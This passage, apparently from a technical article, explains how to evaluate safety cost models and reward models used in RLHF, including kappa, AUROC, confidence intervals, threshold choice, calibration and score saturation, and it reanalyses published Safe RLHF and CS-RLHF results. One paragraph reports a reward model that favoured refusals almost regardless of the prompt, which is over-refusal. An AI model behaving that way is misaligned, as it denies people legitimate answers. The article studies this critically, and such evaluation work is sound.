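| Cohen's kappa | 0.10 | 0.94 |

The Safe RLHF model looks best in the first row because it missed no unsafe replies, but it flagged 956 of the 1,000 replies, including 422 safe ones. Flagging every reply would have given an accuracy of 53.4 percent, only 4.4 points below the model's.

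The verdicts contained little information, as measured by kappa. A model that flagged 95.6 percent of replies regardless of content would agree with the labels 53.1 percent of the time (0.534 × 0.956 + 0.466 × 0.044). Kappa is therefore (0.578 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531), or about 0.10.

The counts don't determine the AUROC. The 44 safe replies that passed must have scored below every unsafe reply, but the other 422 safe replies could have scored above or below the unsafe ones, so any AUROC from 0.09 to 1 is possible. The model might have ranked the replies almost perfectly but had a badly placed boundary, or it might have ranked them poorly.

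### Possible reasons for the gap

An accuracy of 57.8 percent is 28 points below the 85.83 percent that Dai and colleagues reported for the unified cost model. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the 95 percent interval for 578 correct verdicts out of 1,000 is about 55 to 61 percent. A different mix of replies probably doesn't explain it either. A model with 100 percent sensitivity and 9.4 percent specificity reaches 85.83 percent accuracy only if 84 percent of the replies are unsafe, but people found about half of even Alpaca-7B's replies harmful on the Safe RLHF evaluation prompts.

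Pandit and colleagues blame the pairwise part of the training loss, an argument the next section examines. That can't be the whole explanation here, because Dai and colleagues trained the unified model with the same kind of loss and still reported 85.83 percent.

Pandit and colleagues don't state which checkpoint they used, and a different checkpoint could account for part of the gap. All four cost models scored far above 57.8 percent in the 2023 table, but a model from one round might do worse on replies from another.

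They don't state the template either. A wrong template could raise the scores of safe and unsafe replies alike, which would fit the pattern of errors. It is less plausible that the code ignored the trained output layer and used a random one. All 44 replies that passed were safe, and the chance of that would be less than one in a trillion if the verdicts were unrelated to the labels. The sign of the final verdicts was not reversed either, because the model would then have passed the unsafe replies.

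The scores that Pandit and colleagues report for the Safe RLHF model suggest a problem with the threshold. They all lie between 0 and 1, whereas PKU-Alignment shows a raw score of −7.66 for a harmless greeting. If the logistic function σ produced the reported values, a cost of zero would become 0.5, and the greeting would score less than 0.001. But Pandit and colleagues report 0.586 for a list of ways to pass the time at an airport, and higher scores for other harmless replies. This comparison is only suggestive because the texts differ.

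Rescaling the observed range of costs is another way to get values from 0 to 1. If the costs ran from −15 to 5, a cost of zero would become 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag a reply with a cost of −3. But no threshold could fit all the printed examples. A refusal to suggest a place to commit murder scored 0.985, while a reply about smuggling information past surveillance, which people labelled unsafe, scored 0.839, so any threshold that flags the smuggling reply also flags the refusal.

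The swapped sign is another possible explanation. If Pandit and colleagues trained the Safe RLHF cost model themselves and used the sign convention in their example, mixed pairs would have pulled its scores towards the boundary. A small upward shift could then have put nearly all the scores on the unsafe side. Their paper doesn't show that this happened.

The data may also have changed. The model cards list PKU-SafeRLHF as the training data, but that name covers more than one version. PKU-Alignment's card for the second-round cost model cites the 2023 BeaverTails paper, while Ji and colleagues describe the larger 2024 dataset, which has replies from other models and labels made with help from GPT-4. An older cost model tested on the later version would have had to score unfamiliar replies labelled under partly different rules. The CS-RLHF model would not have had this disadvantage, because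 it learned from the same split. Still, new labelling rules alone would explain the result only if the earlier annotators would have called most of the 422 flagged replies unsafe.

The cause is unknown, and the test is better evidence about one setup than about Safe RLHF cost models in general. Scoring the same 1,000 replies with the published unified checkpoint, using the template on its model card, and reporting the raw costs could narrow down the cause. An AUROC near 1 with poor specificity would suggest that the zero point is the problem, while a low AUROC would suggest a problem with the data, the checkpoint or the way the replies were entered.

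### Precision on the replies that pass

Pandit and colleagues also had people review replies to 1,000 prompts from their own test data. Two policies, one trained with Safe RLHF and the other with CS-RLHF, answered each prompt, and both cost models scored all the replies. Pandit and colleagues report precision, meaning the share of the replies passed by a cost model that people also judged safe.

| Policy that wrote the replies | Cost model | Replies passed | Judged safe by people | Precision |
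|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 91.5% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 786 | 714 | 90.8% |
| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 94.3% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 898 | 842 | 93.8% |

The Safe RLHF cost model has slightly higher precision on both sets of replies, but it rejects most of the safe ones. At least 714 of the Safe RLHF policy's 1,000 replies were safe, because people confirmed that many among the replies the other cost model passed. The Safe RLHF cost model passed only 86 safe replies from this set, so its specificity there is at most 12 percent. The same reasoning gives a limit of 26 percent on the CS-RLHF policy's replies.

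Precision also looks high whenever most replies are safe. If at least 71 percent are safe, a cost model that passes replies at random has an expected precision of at least 71 percent. In the earlier test on 1,000 labelled replies, the Safe RLHF model's precision was 100 percent, because all 44 replies it passed were safe.

Pandit and colleagues claim about 92 percent "alignment with human safety judgments" for their own cost model. This appears to be its precision over both sets of replies, since 1,556 of the 1,684 replies it passed were safe. The table gives no human verdicts on the replies the model flagged, so we can't tell from it how many were false alarms or how much of the harm the model caught.

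### XSTest

Pandit and colleagues also had both policies answer all 450 XSTest prompts, of which 250 are benign and 200 harmful. They combined the results into one score:

score = 0.7 × (correct verdicts on benign prompts / 250) + 0.3 × (correct refusals of harmful prompts / 200)

On the Safe RLHF policy's replies, the CS-RLHF cost model scored 0.91 and the Safe RLHF cost model 0.07, while the figure from human verdicts was 0.89. On the CS-RLHF policy's replies, the same three figures were 0.96, 0.32 and 0.92. Pandit and colleagues attribute the Safe RLHF cost model's low scores to a reaction to keywords. In the first set, that model was counted as correct on only 18 benign and 14 harmful prompts.

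The second count is odd for a model that flags nearly everything, because such a model should have done well there if flagging a reply to a harmful prompt counted as correct. The count would make sense if a refusal counted as correct only when the cost model passed it. Both parts of the score would then reward the cost model for passing replies, and a model that passed all 450 would get a perfect score of 1.

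The score also compares totals instead of individual verdicts. On the first set, the CS-RLHF cost model had 225 correct verdicts on benign prompts and 187 on harmful ones, while people had 221 and 179. Totals can be this similar even if the model and people disagree on many replies, because the disagreements can cancel out. Sensitivity and specificity against the human verdict on each reply, reported separately for benign and harmful prompts, would be more useful for measuring agreement.

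The keyword explanation also needs a comparison group. A cost model that flags 91 percent of all safe replies will flag most safe replies containing the word "kill", even if the word has no effect on its score. The explanation would be convincing if the model flagged similar safe replies without such keywords much less often.

### Margins of error

In a separate test on only 48 jailbreak items, Pandit and colleagues reported 98 percent accuracy for their cost model. Their figures for the 27 safe and 21 unsafe items imply that the model made one error, flagging a safe reply as unsafe.

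The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed accuracy and n the number of items. With 47 correct out of 48, it gives an interval from 94 to 102 percent, which is impossible. The Wilson interval works better with small samples and proportions near 0 or 1. For a 95 percent interval, with z = 1.96, its ends are

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

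For this test, the interval runs from about 89 to 99.6 percent. Sensitivity is less certain because it depends only on the 21 unsafe items. The model caught them all, but the interval for sensitivity extends down to 85 percent. A cost model that misses one unsafe reply in ten could still catch all 21.

These formulas treat every item as independent, which isn't true when several replies or pairs come from one prompt. Resampling whole prompts, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap, corrects for this. A computer draws 500 prompts at random from a set of 500, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn prompt keeps all its replies, pairs and labels. The computer recalculates the measure on this new set and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

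Suppose an evaluator ranks 75 percent of 1,000 pairs correctly, with ten pairs from each of 100 prompts. If the pairs were independent, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 2.7 points. If errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, and the margin widens to 4.5 points. The 1,000 pairs then contain about as much information as 357 independent ones.

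Resampling also works for comparing two evaluators. Each resample should use the same prompts for both and record the difference between their results, because prompts that are hard for one are often hard for the other. The method fails when an evaluator makes no errors, as with the 534 unsafe replies that the Safe RLHF model flagged. Every resample would then give 100 percent, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty. If each of those replies came from a different prompt, the Wilson interval would start at 99.3 percent.

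### Finding where the errors fall

An evaluator can score well overall and still miss most harm of one kind. The category and severity labels in PKU-SafeRLHF let a developer calculate sensitivity for each kind and level of harm. Specificity is harder to break down because a safe reply has no harm category. A developer can instead group safe replies by the topic of the prompt, for example by putting refusals to explain fraud alongside harmful replies about fraud.

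Rates measured on small categories are unreliable. JailbreakBench, a public set of adversarial prompts, has 20 prompts in each of ten categories, so with one reply per prompt a single verdict changes a category's rate by five points. If a cost model caught 19 of 20 unsafe replies, the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity would run from 76 to 99 percent. With many categories, some will also look unusual by chance. Even if a cost model were equally sensitive to all 19 PKU-SafeRLHF categories, about one of the 95 percent intervals would, on average, miss the true value. A surprising result in one category is a reason to collect more labels there.

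Categories describe the harm, but the cause of an error may be something else in the text, such as its length or wording. *SEAL* (2025) looks for such causes by regressing reward model scores on features of the text. Applied to a cost model, a simple version would be

C = a + b·h + c₁·w + c₂·r + c₃·log(length) + error

Here h is 1 if people labelled the reply unsafe and 0 otherwise, w is 1 if it contains an alarming word, and r is 1 if it opens with a refusal. The regression finds the values of a, b and the other coefficients that best fit the scores. If c₁ is 1.5, the cost model scores replies with alarming words 1.5 higher on average than replies with the same human label, length and kind of opening but no such words. A strongly negative c₂ would suggest that the model lowers the score too much for an opening refusal, even when harmful information follows it.

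For a reward model, the regression should predict the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt from the differences in their features. The arbitrary constant for each prompt then cancels.

A second regression can use the evaluator's mistakes as the outcome. It is best fitted separately to safe and unsafe replies, because the same bias can have opposite effects on the two error rates. For example, a cost model that assigns higher costs to replies containing alarming words will raise more false alarms on safe replies but miss fewer unsafe ones. In a combined regression, these effects could cancel and hide the bias.

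These coefficients don't prove that a feature caused the error. Replies with alarming words are harmful more often, and some human labels are wrong. If annotators missed the harm in some of those replies, the regression would attribute the higher scores to the words even though the cost model was right. A developer can check by editing the text, for example by replacing "kill the process" with "stop the process" in computer advice. The meaning stays the same, so a large fall in predicted cost would be direct evidence that the model reacts to the word.

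## Setting the zero point and turning scores into probabilities

The cost model that Pandit and colleagues tested flagged about nine in ten safe replies as unsafe, possibly because its boundary between safe and unsafe replies was misplaced. A developer can use held-out safety labels to check the boundary, move it if necessary, and convert cost scores into probabilities of harm.

### Testing whether zero is the boundary

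The test starts by sorting the labelled replies into bins by cost and finding the share in each bin that people labelled unsafe. If the zero point is right, this share passes one half at a cost of about zero. The table shows an invented set of 1,000 replies, with 200 in each bin. Its third column gives σ(C), the model's probability of harm, at the middle of each bin. The last column comes from a correction explained below.

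| Cost | Labelled unsafe by people | Probability from σ(C) | Probability after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 4 (2.0%) | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| −2 to 0 | 15 (7.5%) | 26.9% | 7.6% |
| 0 to 2 | 50 (25.0%) | 73.1% | 25.0% |
| 2 to 4 | 115 (57.5%) | 95.3% | 57.4% |
| 4 to 6 | 169 (84.5%) | 99.3% | 84.6% |

A straight line between the midpoints of the third and fourth bins reaches 50 percent unsafe at a cost of about 2.5, so zero is too low a boundary for these replies. Chance is unlikely to explain this. If zero were the right boundary, most replies in the bin from 0 to 2 would be unsafe, but the 95 percent Wilson interval for that bin's unsafe share is 20 to 31 percent. Resampling whole prompts gives an interval for the cost at which the unsafe share reaches 50 percent.

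The crossing point also depends on the share of unsafe replies in the set. At any given cost, the odds that a reply is unsafe equal the overall odds of harm multiplied by how much more common that cost is among unsafe replies than among safe ones. In the example, 35.3 percent of replies are unsafe. If a policy gave unsafe replies only 5 percent of the time, and the spread of costs within each group matched the table, the odds of harm at every cost would fall to about a tenth of their former value. The crossing point would then move from about 2.6 to 5.9 on the fitted curve described below. A developer who oversampled harmful replies therefore has to reweight the set before looking for the crossing point. Two policies with different harm rates can also have different crossing points, even if the cost model scores their replies in the same way.

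### Choosing another threshold

The cost at which half the replies are unsafe is the best threshold only if missing an unsafe reply is as bad as flagging a safe one. If a miss is w times as bad as a false alarm, flagging replies whose probability of harm exceeds 1 / (1 + w) minimizes the expected loss. For w = 5, this probability is one in six. The next table applies four thresholds to the same 1,000 replies.

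| Threshold | Unsafe replies missed | Safe replies flagged | Total loss if both errors count once | Total loss if a miss counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 451 | 455 | 471 |
| 0 | 19 | 266 | 285 | 361 |
| 2 | 69 | 116 | 185 | 461 |
| 4 | 184 | 31 | 215 | 951 |

Of the four thresholds, 2 is best when both errors count equally, but zero is best when a miss counts five times as much as the other error. A developer should state the relative weight of the two errors before looking at the results, because almost any threshold can be justified under some weight.

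The threshold that does best on a set of labels usually does so partly by luck. A developer can choose the threshold using half of the prompts and report sensitivity and specificity on the other half. If the results are much worse on the second half, the first half was probably too small.

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, used a stricter procedure for choosing thresholds, which does not always produce one. They worked on simulated control tasks, not on language. They trained a scoring model on comparisons of short clips and used it to select safe recordings for a policy to imitate. To set the threshold, they drew 200 recordings at random and checked only whether each had exceeded its cost budget. Starting with the strictest threshold, they tested whether these labels ruled out an unsafe share above 25 percent among the selected recordings. They loosened the threshold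 until the test failed and kept the last one that had passed. If the strictest threshold failed, they fell back on a cautious selection and reported it as uncertified.

The same kind of test works for the replies a cost model passes. Suppose a developer wants to show, at a 10 percent error level, that at most 5 percent of them are unsafe. A random sample of 45 replies, each from a different prompt, is enough if none are unsafe. If one is unsafe, the sample must include 77 replies.

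The 10 percent limit applies to how often the procedure issues a wrong certificate across all draws, including those where it issues none, so more than 10 percent of the issued certificates can be wrong. Haroon and Fleming's procedure issued a certificate in fewer than 1 percent of repeated draws on a simulated task called Ant, and every one of those certificates was wrong. A certificate therefore deserves less trust when the procedure would rarely issue one.

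Haroon and Fleming also tested whether comparisons could replace the labels. With the 200 labels, and the cautious fallback where needed, policies stayed within their cost budgets on 12 of 15 tasks. When a rule based on held-out preferences set the threshold instead, they did so on only 4 of 15. Some drop is expected, because comparisons alone don't show where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. The result is only indirect evidence for language models, and the preferences came from the simulator's cost function, not from people. Another rule for setting a threshold from preferences might also have done better.

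### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram plots the observed share of unsafe replies in each bin against the model's predicted probability. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. The points for σ(C) in the first table all lie below the diagonal, so the model overestimates the probability of harm in every bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. For bins b with n_b replies out of n, it is

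ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | predicted share in b − observed share in b |

In the example, the gaps are 2.7, 19.4, 48.1, 37.8 and 14.8 percentage points, and the ECE is their average, about 0.25. The calculation treats every reply in a bin as having the bin's middle cost.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins can hide errors, because predictions that are too high at one end cancel those that are too low at the other. Narrow bins contain few replies, so chance alone produces gaps between predicted and observed rates. If the true probability is one half, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 9 percentage points in a bin of 20 replies and about 3 points in a bin of 200. An ECE reported without the number of bins and replies is hard to interpret.

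The Brier score needs no bins. For each reply i, let p_i be the predicted probability of harm and let y_i be 1 if people labelled the reply unsafe and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

The probabilities from σ(C) score 0.217 in the example, where zero is perfect. Predicting 35.3 percent for every reply would score 0.228, so these probabilities are barely better than a constant. Miscalibration contributes 0.087 of the 0.217, which is the average squared gap in the table. The other 0.130 remains because each bin contains both safe and unsafe replies, and assigning new probabilities to the bins cannot remove it.

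### Rescaling the scores

Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt proposed in 1999, fits a logistic curve to the labels:

p = σ( a·C + b )

In the example, the best fit has a = 0.70 and b = −1.80. The curve reaches one half at −b/a, a cost of about 2.6, close to the 2.5 from the straight line. An a below 1 means the original probabilities were too extreme, and a nonzero b means the zero point was wrong. The Brier score falls from 0.217 to 0.130, and the calibration error falls almost to zero. Real labels would give a less tidy result, and a developer should measure the result on prompts not used in the fit.

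Temperature scaling divides the cost by a single positive parameter T, so that p = σ(C/T). This can make probabilities less extreme, but it can't move the boundary, because a cost of zero always gives 50 percent. In the example, replies with a cost of 1 would have a predicted probability above 50 percent for any T, although people labelled only a quarter of them unsafe.

Temperature scaling is the natural choice for a reward model because it calibrates the probability p that people prefer reply A to reply B, and swapping the replies must turn p into 1 − p. Adding a constant to the formula would break this rule. If replies with a score lead of 2 win 73 percent of comparisons instead of the 88 percent that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, dividing the lead by T = 2 corrects the prediction.

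Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the cost rises. Where the labels violate this, it merges neighbouring groups and assigns them their average. If two bins of equal size had unsafe shares of 30 percent and then 20 percent, it would assign 25 percent to both. It can fit shapes that a logistic curve can't, but it needs more labels because it can follow chance variation when they are scarce.

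None of these methods can correct the order in which the cost model ranks replies. When a is positive, Platt scaling gives the reply with the higher cost the higher probability, so the AUROC stays the same. Temperature scaling also preserves the order, and isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order. New labels and a fitted curve may therefore be enough if the AUROC is good and the calibration is poor, but a cost model with a poor AUROC needs retraining or replacing.

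### Whether comparisons push safe replies above zero

Pandit and colleagues argue that the training loss causes misplaced boundaries. When a model compares two harmless replies, it has to give one a higher cost. They claim that comparisons outnumber labels so heavily that this can push a safe reply's cost above zero.

Their example has two safe replies, and people always judge the second more harmful than the first. The first has a fixed cost C₁ of −0.9. With N comparisons between the replies and K labels on the second, the part of the loss that depends on the second reply's cost, C₂, is

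L(C₂) = −N log σ(C₂ − C₁) − K log σ(−C₂)

The comparisons push C₂ up and the labels push it down. The two balance when

N / K = σ(C₂) × ( 1 + e^(C₂ − C₁) )

At C₂ = 0.1, the right side is 0.525 × 3.72, or about 1.95. Pandit and colleagues set N to K(K−1)/2, the number of pairs among K replies, so N/K = (K−1)/2. With five replies, the ratio is 2, which is enough to raise the second safe reply's cost to about +0.1. Solving the equation for the three to six replies per prompt in Safe RLHF gives the following costs.

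| Replies to the prompt | Comparisons per label | Cost of the second safe reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.45 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.12 |
| 5 | 2.0 | +0.12 |
| 6 | 2.5 | +0.31 |

The algebra is correct, but the counting doesn't match the Safe RLHF loss published by Dai and colleagues. Five replies make ten pairs, and each reply appears in only four of them. The loss also averages its label part over pairs, so a reply's label is counted once for every comparison the reply appears in. The ratio of comparisons to label terms is therefore 1 however many replies there are, and C₂ settles halfway between C₁ and zero, at −0.45. The argument holds only if the loss counts each label once per reply, or gives comparisons more weight for some other reason.

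It also needs C₁ to stay at −0.9. The following derivation is original and goes beyond the one that Pandit and colleagues published. If both costs can change, and each reply has K labels, the loss is

L(C₁, C₂) = −N log σ(C₂ − C₁) − K log σ(−C₂) − K log σ(−C₁)

Lowering C₁ reduces both the comparison term and its own label term, so nothing in this loss holds C₁ at −0.9. Now let C₁ = −2t and C₂ = −t for a positive number t. The second reply still has the higher cost, both are on the safe side, and the loss becomes

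L = (N + K) log(1 + e^(−t)) + K log(1 + e^(−2t))

As t grows, this loss tends to zero for any N and K. With ten comparisons and five labels on each reply, the loss is 8.56 for the fixed-score solution of −0.9 and +0.12, but 0.10 for costs of −10 and −5. The model can therefore fit any number of comparisons while giving both replies negative costs, which count as safe.

The effect therefore depends on something that stops the scores from falling. This could be the penalty on squared scores that Dai and colleagues used with a weight of 0.01 in their later rounds. With two comparisons and one label per reply, adding 0.01 × (C₁² + C₂²) to the loss gives costs of about −4.9 and −1.9, both still clearly safe. The weight would have to exceed about 0.34 to lift the second reply's cost above zero, and with one comparison per label, no weight would be enough.

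Other factors might limit how far scores move in a real network. It uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it may be unable to lower one reply's cost without lowering others, and training may stop before the scores have moved far. People's verdicts can also conflict, for example when they label one reply safe but rank it as more harmful than a reply they labelled unsafe. The effect Pandit and colleagues describe is therefore possible, but their example doesn't show that it happens in practice.

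Their experiments don't isolate it either. They fine-tuned their cost model from Llama-2-7B-chat, whereas Dai and colleagues built theirs on the original LLaMA-7B, so the two models differ in more than the loss. A better experiment would train two cost models from the same starting network on the same replies, one with comparisons and labels and the other with labels alone, and compare their crossing points on held-out data.

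### Why a threshold may not transfer

Cost limits can differ widely between language models even within one study. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, steered models without retraining them. In one version of the method, the language model writes 20 replies to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest R − λC. The researchers chose the multiplier λ to keep the average cost within a limit, which was −4 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B.

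Chittepu and colleagues used different cost limits for the Llama and Qwen models because the models started from different average costs. With λ at zero, so that only reward decided the choice, the Llama replies had an average cost of −3.50, and a limit of 0.8 would have had no effect on them. A limit of −4 raised λ to about 0.6, and a limit of −4.5 raised it to about 17. No value of λ could bring the average cost down to −5. The researchers described the Qwen model as needing a more permissive limit.

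These limits were chosen to be feasible and weren't fitted to human labels, so a cost of −4 on one scale may not mean the same as 0.8 on the other. The Qwen replies may have been more harmful, or the costs may have been on a different scale. The paper says the cost models were trained on harmfulness comparisons with the standard Bradley-Terry objective, which sets no zero point. Human labels on a sample of each model's replies would help distinguish between these explanations.

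A developer should therefore recheck the threshold after changing the cost model, the policies or the prompts. The old curve is a reasonable starting point, but if it predicts that 20 percent of a new sample is unsafe and people label 35 percent unsafe, the developer should refit it.

### Training a model to be calibrated

Developers can also try to build calibration into training. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, define a reward model as calibrated if, among replies with a score of s, the share that is actually good equals s:

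P( reply is good | R = s ) = s

The Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It takes a conversation and a set of safety rules written in ordinary language, and its score comes from the probabilities it assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe". Because the rules are part of the input, changing them can change the score without retraining.

Jiang and colleagues added no separate loss for calibration. They combined an ordinary classification loss with a ranking loss that compares the same conversation under a lenient rule and a strict one. If S is the logarithm of P(safe) / P(unsafe), the ranking loss is meant to be

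−log σ( S(lenient) − S(strict) − m )

where m is the margin by which the lenient score should be higher. The published formula has the two rules the other way round, which would reward a higher safety score under the stricter rule. This is probably a misprint, because the trained model ordered 78 percent of such pairs correctly on a test set made from BeaverTails.

A language model wrote the strict and lenient rules, and some of its "stricter" versions flagged fewer replies than the lenient ones. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if a statistical test indicated that the strict rule flagged more than 95 percent of the replies the lenient rule flagged. They also added and removed categories of harm, so that the same reply could be unsafe under one set of rules and safe under another.

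They measured the results with smooth calibration error, a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that averages over neighbouring scores instead of dividing them into bins. Lower values mean better calibration.

| Model | BeaverTails | CoSApien | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | 0.144 | 0.169 | 0.110 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, a safety classifier | 0.092 | 0.156 | 0.042 |
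| CSRM without strictness pairs or varied categories | 0.056 | 0.141 | 0.057 |
| CSRM with strictness pairs only | 0.049 | 0.123 | 0.033 |
| Full CSRM | 0.017 | 0.076 | 0.047 |

The full model has the lowest error on BeaverTails and CoSApien but not on WildGuardMix. Jiang and colleagues credit the strictness pairs with most of the improvement in calibration. Their figures don't seem to support this for BeaverTails and CoSApien, where the varied categories reduced the error more than the strictness pairs did. On WildGuardMix, the varied categories increased the error.

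The full model's error was more than four times as high on CoSApien as on BeaverTails. The training data included examples from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix but not from CoSApien. The CoSApien figure is less certain because it comes from only 200 conversations, but the difference is a reason to check a model against labels from its intended use, even if it was trained for calibration.

Adding the varied categories improved calibration on BeaverTails but made the ranking worse. The calibration error fell from 0.049 to 0.017, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on the order of the scores, fell from 0.980 to 0.965. A developer who can rescale the scores afterwards might prefer the version without them, which ranks better. The main comparison doesn't apply Platt or temperature scaling to the competing models, so it doesn't show whether the new training method calibrates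 better than a curve fitted to a few hundred labels.

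## Finding out whether the scores have saturated

Scores have saturated when they bunch together and no longer distinguish replies that people distinguish. A summary table can't show this by itself, because two policies can have almost the same safety score for several reasons. A formula may have squeezed different costs into nearly the same number, almost every reply may fall on the same side of the threshold, or the cost model may score mild and severe harm the same. The policies may also be equally safe on those prompts. Scores for individual replies, together with human labels, can show which explanation applies.

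| Cause | What to check | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| A formula or limit compresses the scores | Histogram of raw scores, share of reported scores at the limits | Raw scores vary where reported scores do not |
| Nearly all verdicts fall on one side | Entropy of the verdicts, share of unsafe replies at each level of cost | Verdicts vary much less than human labels |
| The prompts are easy | Human labels on a sample, replies from a policy known to be unsafe | People also find nearly every reply safe |
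| The scores ignore severity | Scores and agreement at each severity level | Severe replies score no higher than minor ones |

### Scores compressed by a formula

The logistic function σ turns a raw cost of 6 into 0.9975 and a raw cost of 10 into 0.99995, so a difference of 4 shrinks to 0.0024, and rounding to two decimals removes it. Pandit and colleagues define the cost in CS-RLHF as σ of a classifier's raw output, so anyone using their model should save the raw output as well.

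The formula C = log( p / (1 − p) ) recovers the raw cost from the reported value p if p has enough decimals. Rounding to three decimals turns every cost above 7.6 into 1.000, and no formula can then tell those costs apart. Storing p in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, also rounds σ of any cost above about 6.2 to exactly 1. Very negative costs stay distinct because the format is much more precise near 0, so the loss affects the most harmful replies. Clipping at an upper limit of 5 similarly turns costs of 6 and 10 into 5, and the original values are lost unless someone saved them.

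Comparing a histogram of the raw scores with a histogram of the reported scores shows whether the formula has compressed them. Suppose 40 percent of the reported scores are 0.99 or higher, and the raw costs behind them range from 4.6 to 15. The cost model distinguishes these replies, but their reported scores differ by at most 0.01. If the raw costs also bunch together, the formula didn't cause the bunching, and using raw scores won't separate the replies.

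Compression matters little when estimating a harm rate. If σ(C) is calibrated, replies scored 0.9975 and 0.99995 are both almost certainly unsafe, and the difference hardly affects the average. Compression matters more when a developer wants to rank the worst replies or compare policies by an average of compressed scores.

*CogEvol* (2026), a report on models that generate teaching materials, uses a benchmark that converts each page's raw score into a display score with a formula that flattens out near 0 and 100. This conversion reversed the order of two models. One of the team's own models averaged 57.96 on the raw score and 93.68 on the display score, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 57.60 and 94.01. The team therefore ranked the models by raw score. The raw gap is only 0.36 points over 127 topics, so that order could also be due to chance.

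### Verdicts on one side of the threshold

Entropy measures how much a set of verdicts varies. If an evaluator flags a share q of the replies, the entropy of its verdicts in bits is

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

It is 1 bit when the evaluator flags half of the replies and 0 when it flags all or none. The Safe RLHF cost model that flagged 95.6 percent of 1,000 replies in the test by Pandit and colleagues therefore produced

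0.956 × 0.065 + 0.044 × 4.506 = 0.26 bits per verdict

People had labelled 53.4 percent of the same replies unsafe, so the labels have an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit. The verdicts could therefore convey at most about a quarter of the information in the labels, even if all their variation had followed the labels.

The model's verdict removes little of the uncertainty about a reply's label. Without the verdict, that uncertainty is 0.997 bits. All 44 replies that the model passed were safe, so no uncertainty remains for them. Of the 956 that it flagged, 55.9 percent were unsafe, which leaves 0.990 bits of uncertainty for each. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.956 × 0.990, or 0.947 bits, so a verdict reduces the uncertainty by an average of 0.05 bits, a quantity called mutual information. The table compares the two cost models, using the published counts.

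| | Safe RLHF cost model | CS-RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies flagged | 95.6% | 54.8% |
| Entropy of the verdicts | 0.26 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Information about the human labels | 0.05 bits | 0.81 bits |

Low entropy in a cost model's verdicts is suspicious only if it is lower than the entropy of the human labels. People judged 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's replies harmful, which corresponds to 0.17 bits, and a perfect cost model would have the same entropy. High entropy doesn't show that a model can detect harm, since random verdicts with even odds would have an entropy of 1 bit each and carry no information about harm.

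When a cost model labels nearly every reply safe or nearly every reply unsafe, the cause may be a bad threshold or uninformative scores. The share of unsafe replies at each level of cost, also used to test the zero point, shows which it is. A new threshold should help if the share climbs from 2 percent in the lowest tenth of costs to 98 percent in the highest. If the share stays near one half in nine of the ten groups, no threshold will separate most of the safe replies from the unsafe ones.

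Ranking tests can also hide a one-sided evaluator. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on the safety part of RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs. One model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B with the Bradley-Terry loss, correctly ranked 99.3 percent of the XSTest pairs whose prompts should be refused, but only 13.6 percent of those whose prompts should be answered. It apparently preferred refusals almost regardless of the prompt. Someone who saw only its combined safety accuracy of 66.6 percent could mistake this strong bias for mediocre performance overall.

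### An easy prompt set

Nearly all of a policy's replies may score as safe because they are safe. In Safe RLHF, the policies "solved" most of the original safety prompts as training progressed, so Dai and colleagues added red-teaming prompts to keep the prompt mix balanced. A sound cost model's scores would vary little on the solved prompts.

Human labels are the most direct check. If people read 300 randomly chosen replies to different prompts and find none unsafe, the harm rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The evaluator is then mostly correct in rating nearly every reply safe. If people find many unsafe replies, the evaluator is missing them.

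It also helps to have an older or weaker policy answer the same prompts. People labeled about half of Alpaca-7B's replies to the Safe RLHF evaluation prompts harmful. Those prompts could therefore elicit harmful replies, and Beaver-v3's low rate reflects a change in the policy. If the weaker policy's replies were also nearly all safe, the prompts would be too easy to show a difference between the two policies. If people labeled its replies harmful but the cost model scored them as safe, the problem would be the cost model.

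Harder prompts can reveal differences between policies that easier prompts don't show. On the 1,000 test prompts that Pandit and colleagues gave to both policies, the CS-RLHF cost model flagged 21.4 percent of the Safe RLHF policy's replies as unsafe and 10.2 percent of the CS-RLHF policy's. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, it flagged 98 of the Safe RLHF policy's replies and 14 of the CS-RLHF policy's, so the gap grew from 11 to 70 percentage points. However, the CS-RLHF policy was trained to score well on the same cost model that produced these results, so human labels would have to confirm the size of the gap.

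A harder prompt set doesn't fix a faulty evaluator, and it changes what the result means. A harm rate on jailbreaks is weak evidence of how often ordinary users get harmful replies. Prompts found by attacking one policy are also biased against it, because people kept the ones that worked on it. The red-teaming prompts in the Safe RLHF evaluation set, for example, targeted weaknesses of the Beaver policies and not of Alpaca-7B. A fairer set would use attacks written without reference to any of the policies, or equal numbers developed against each.

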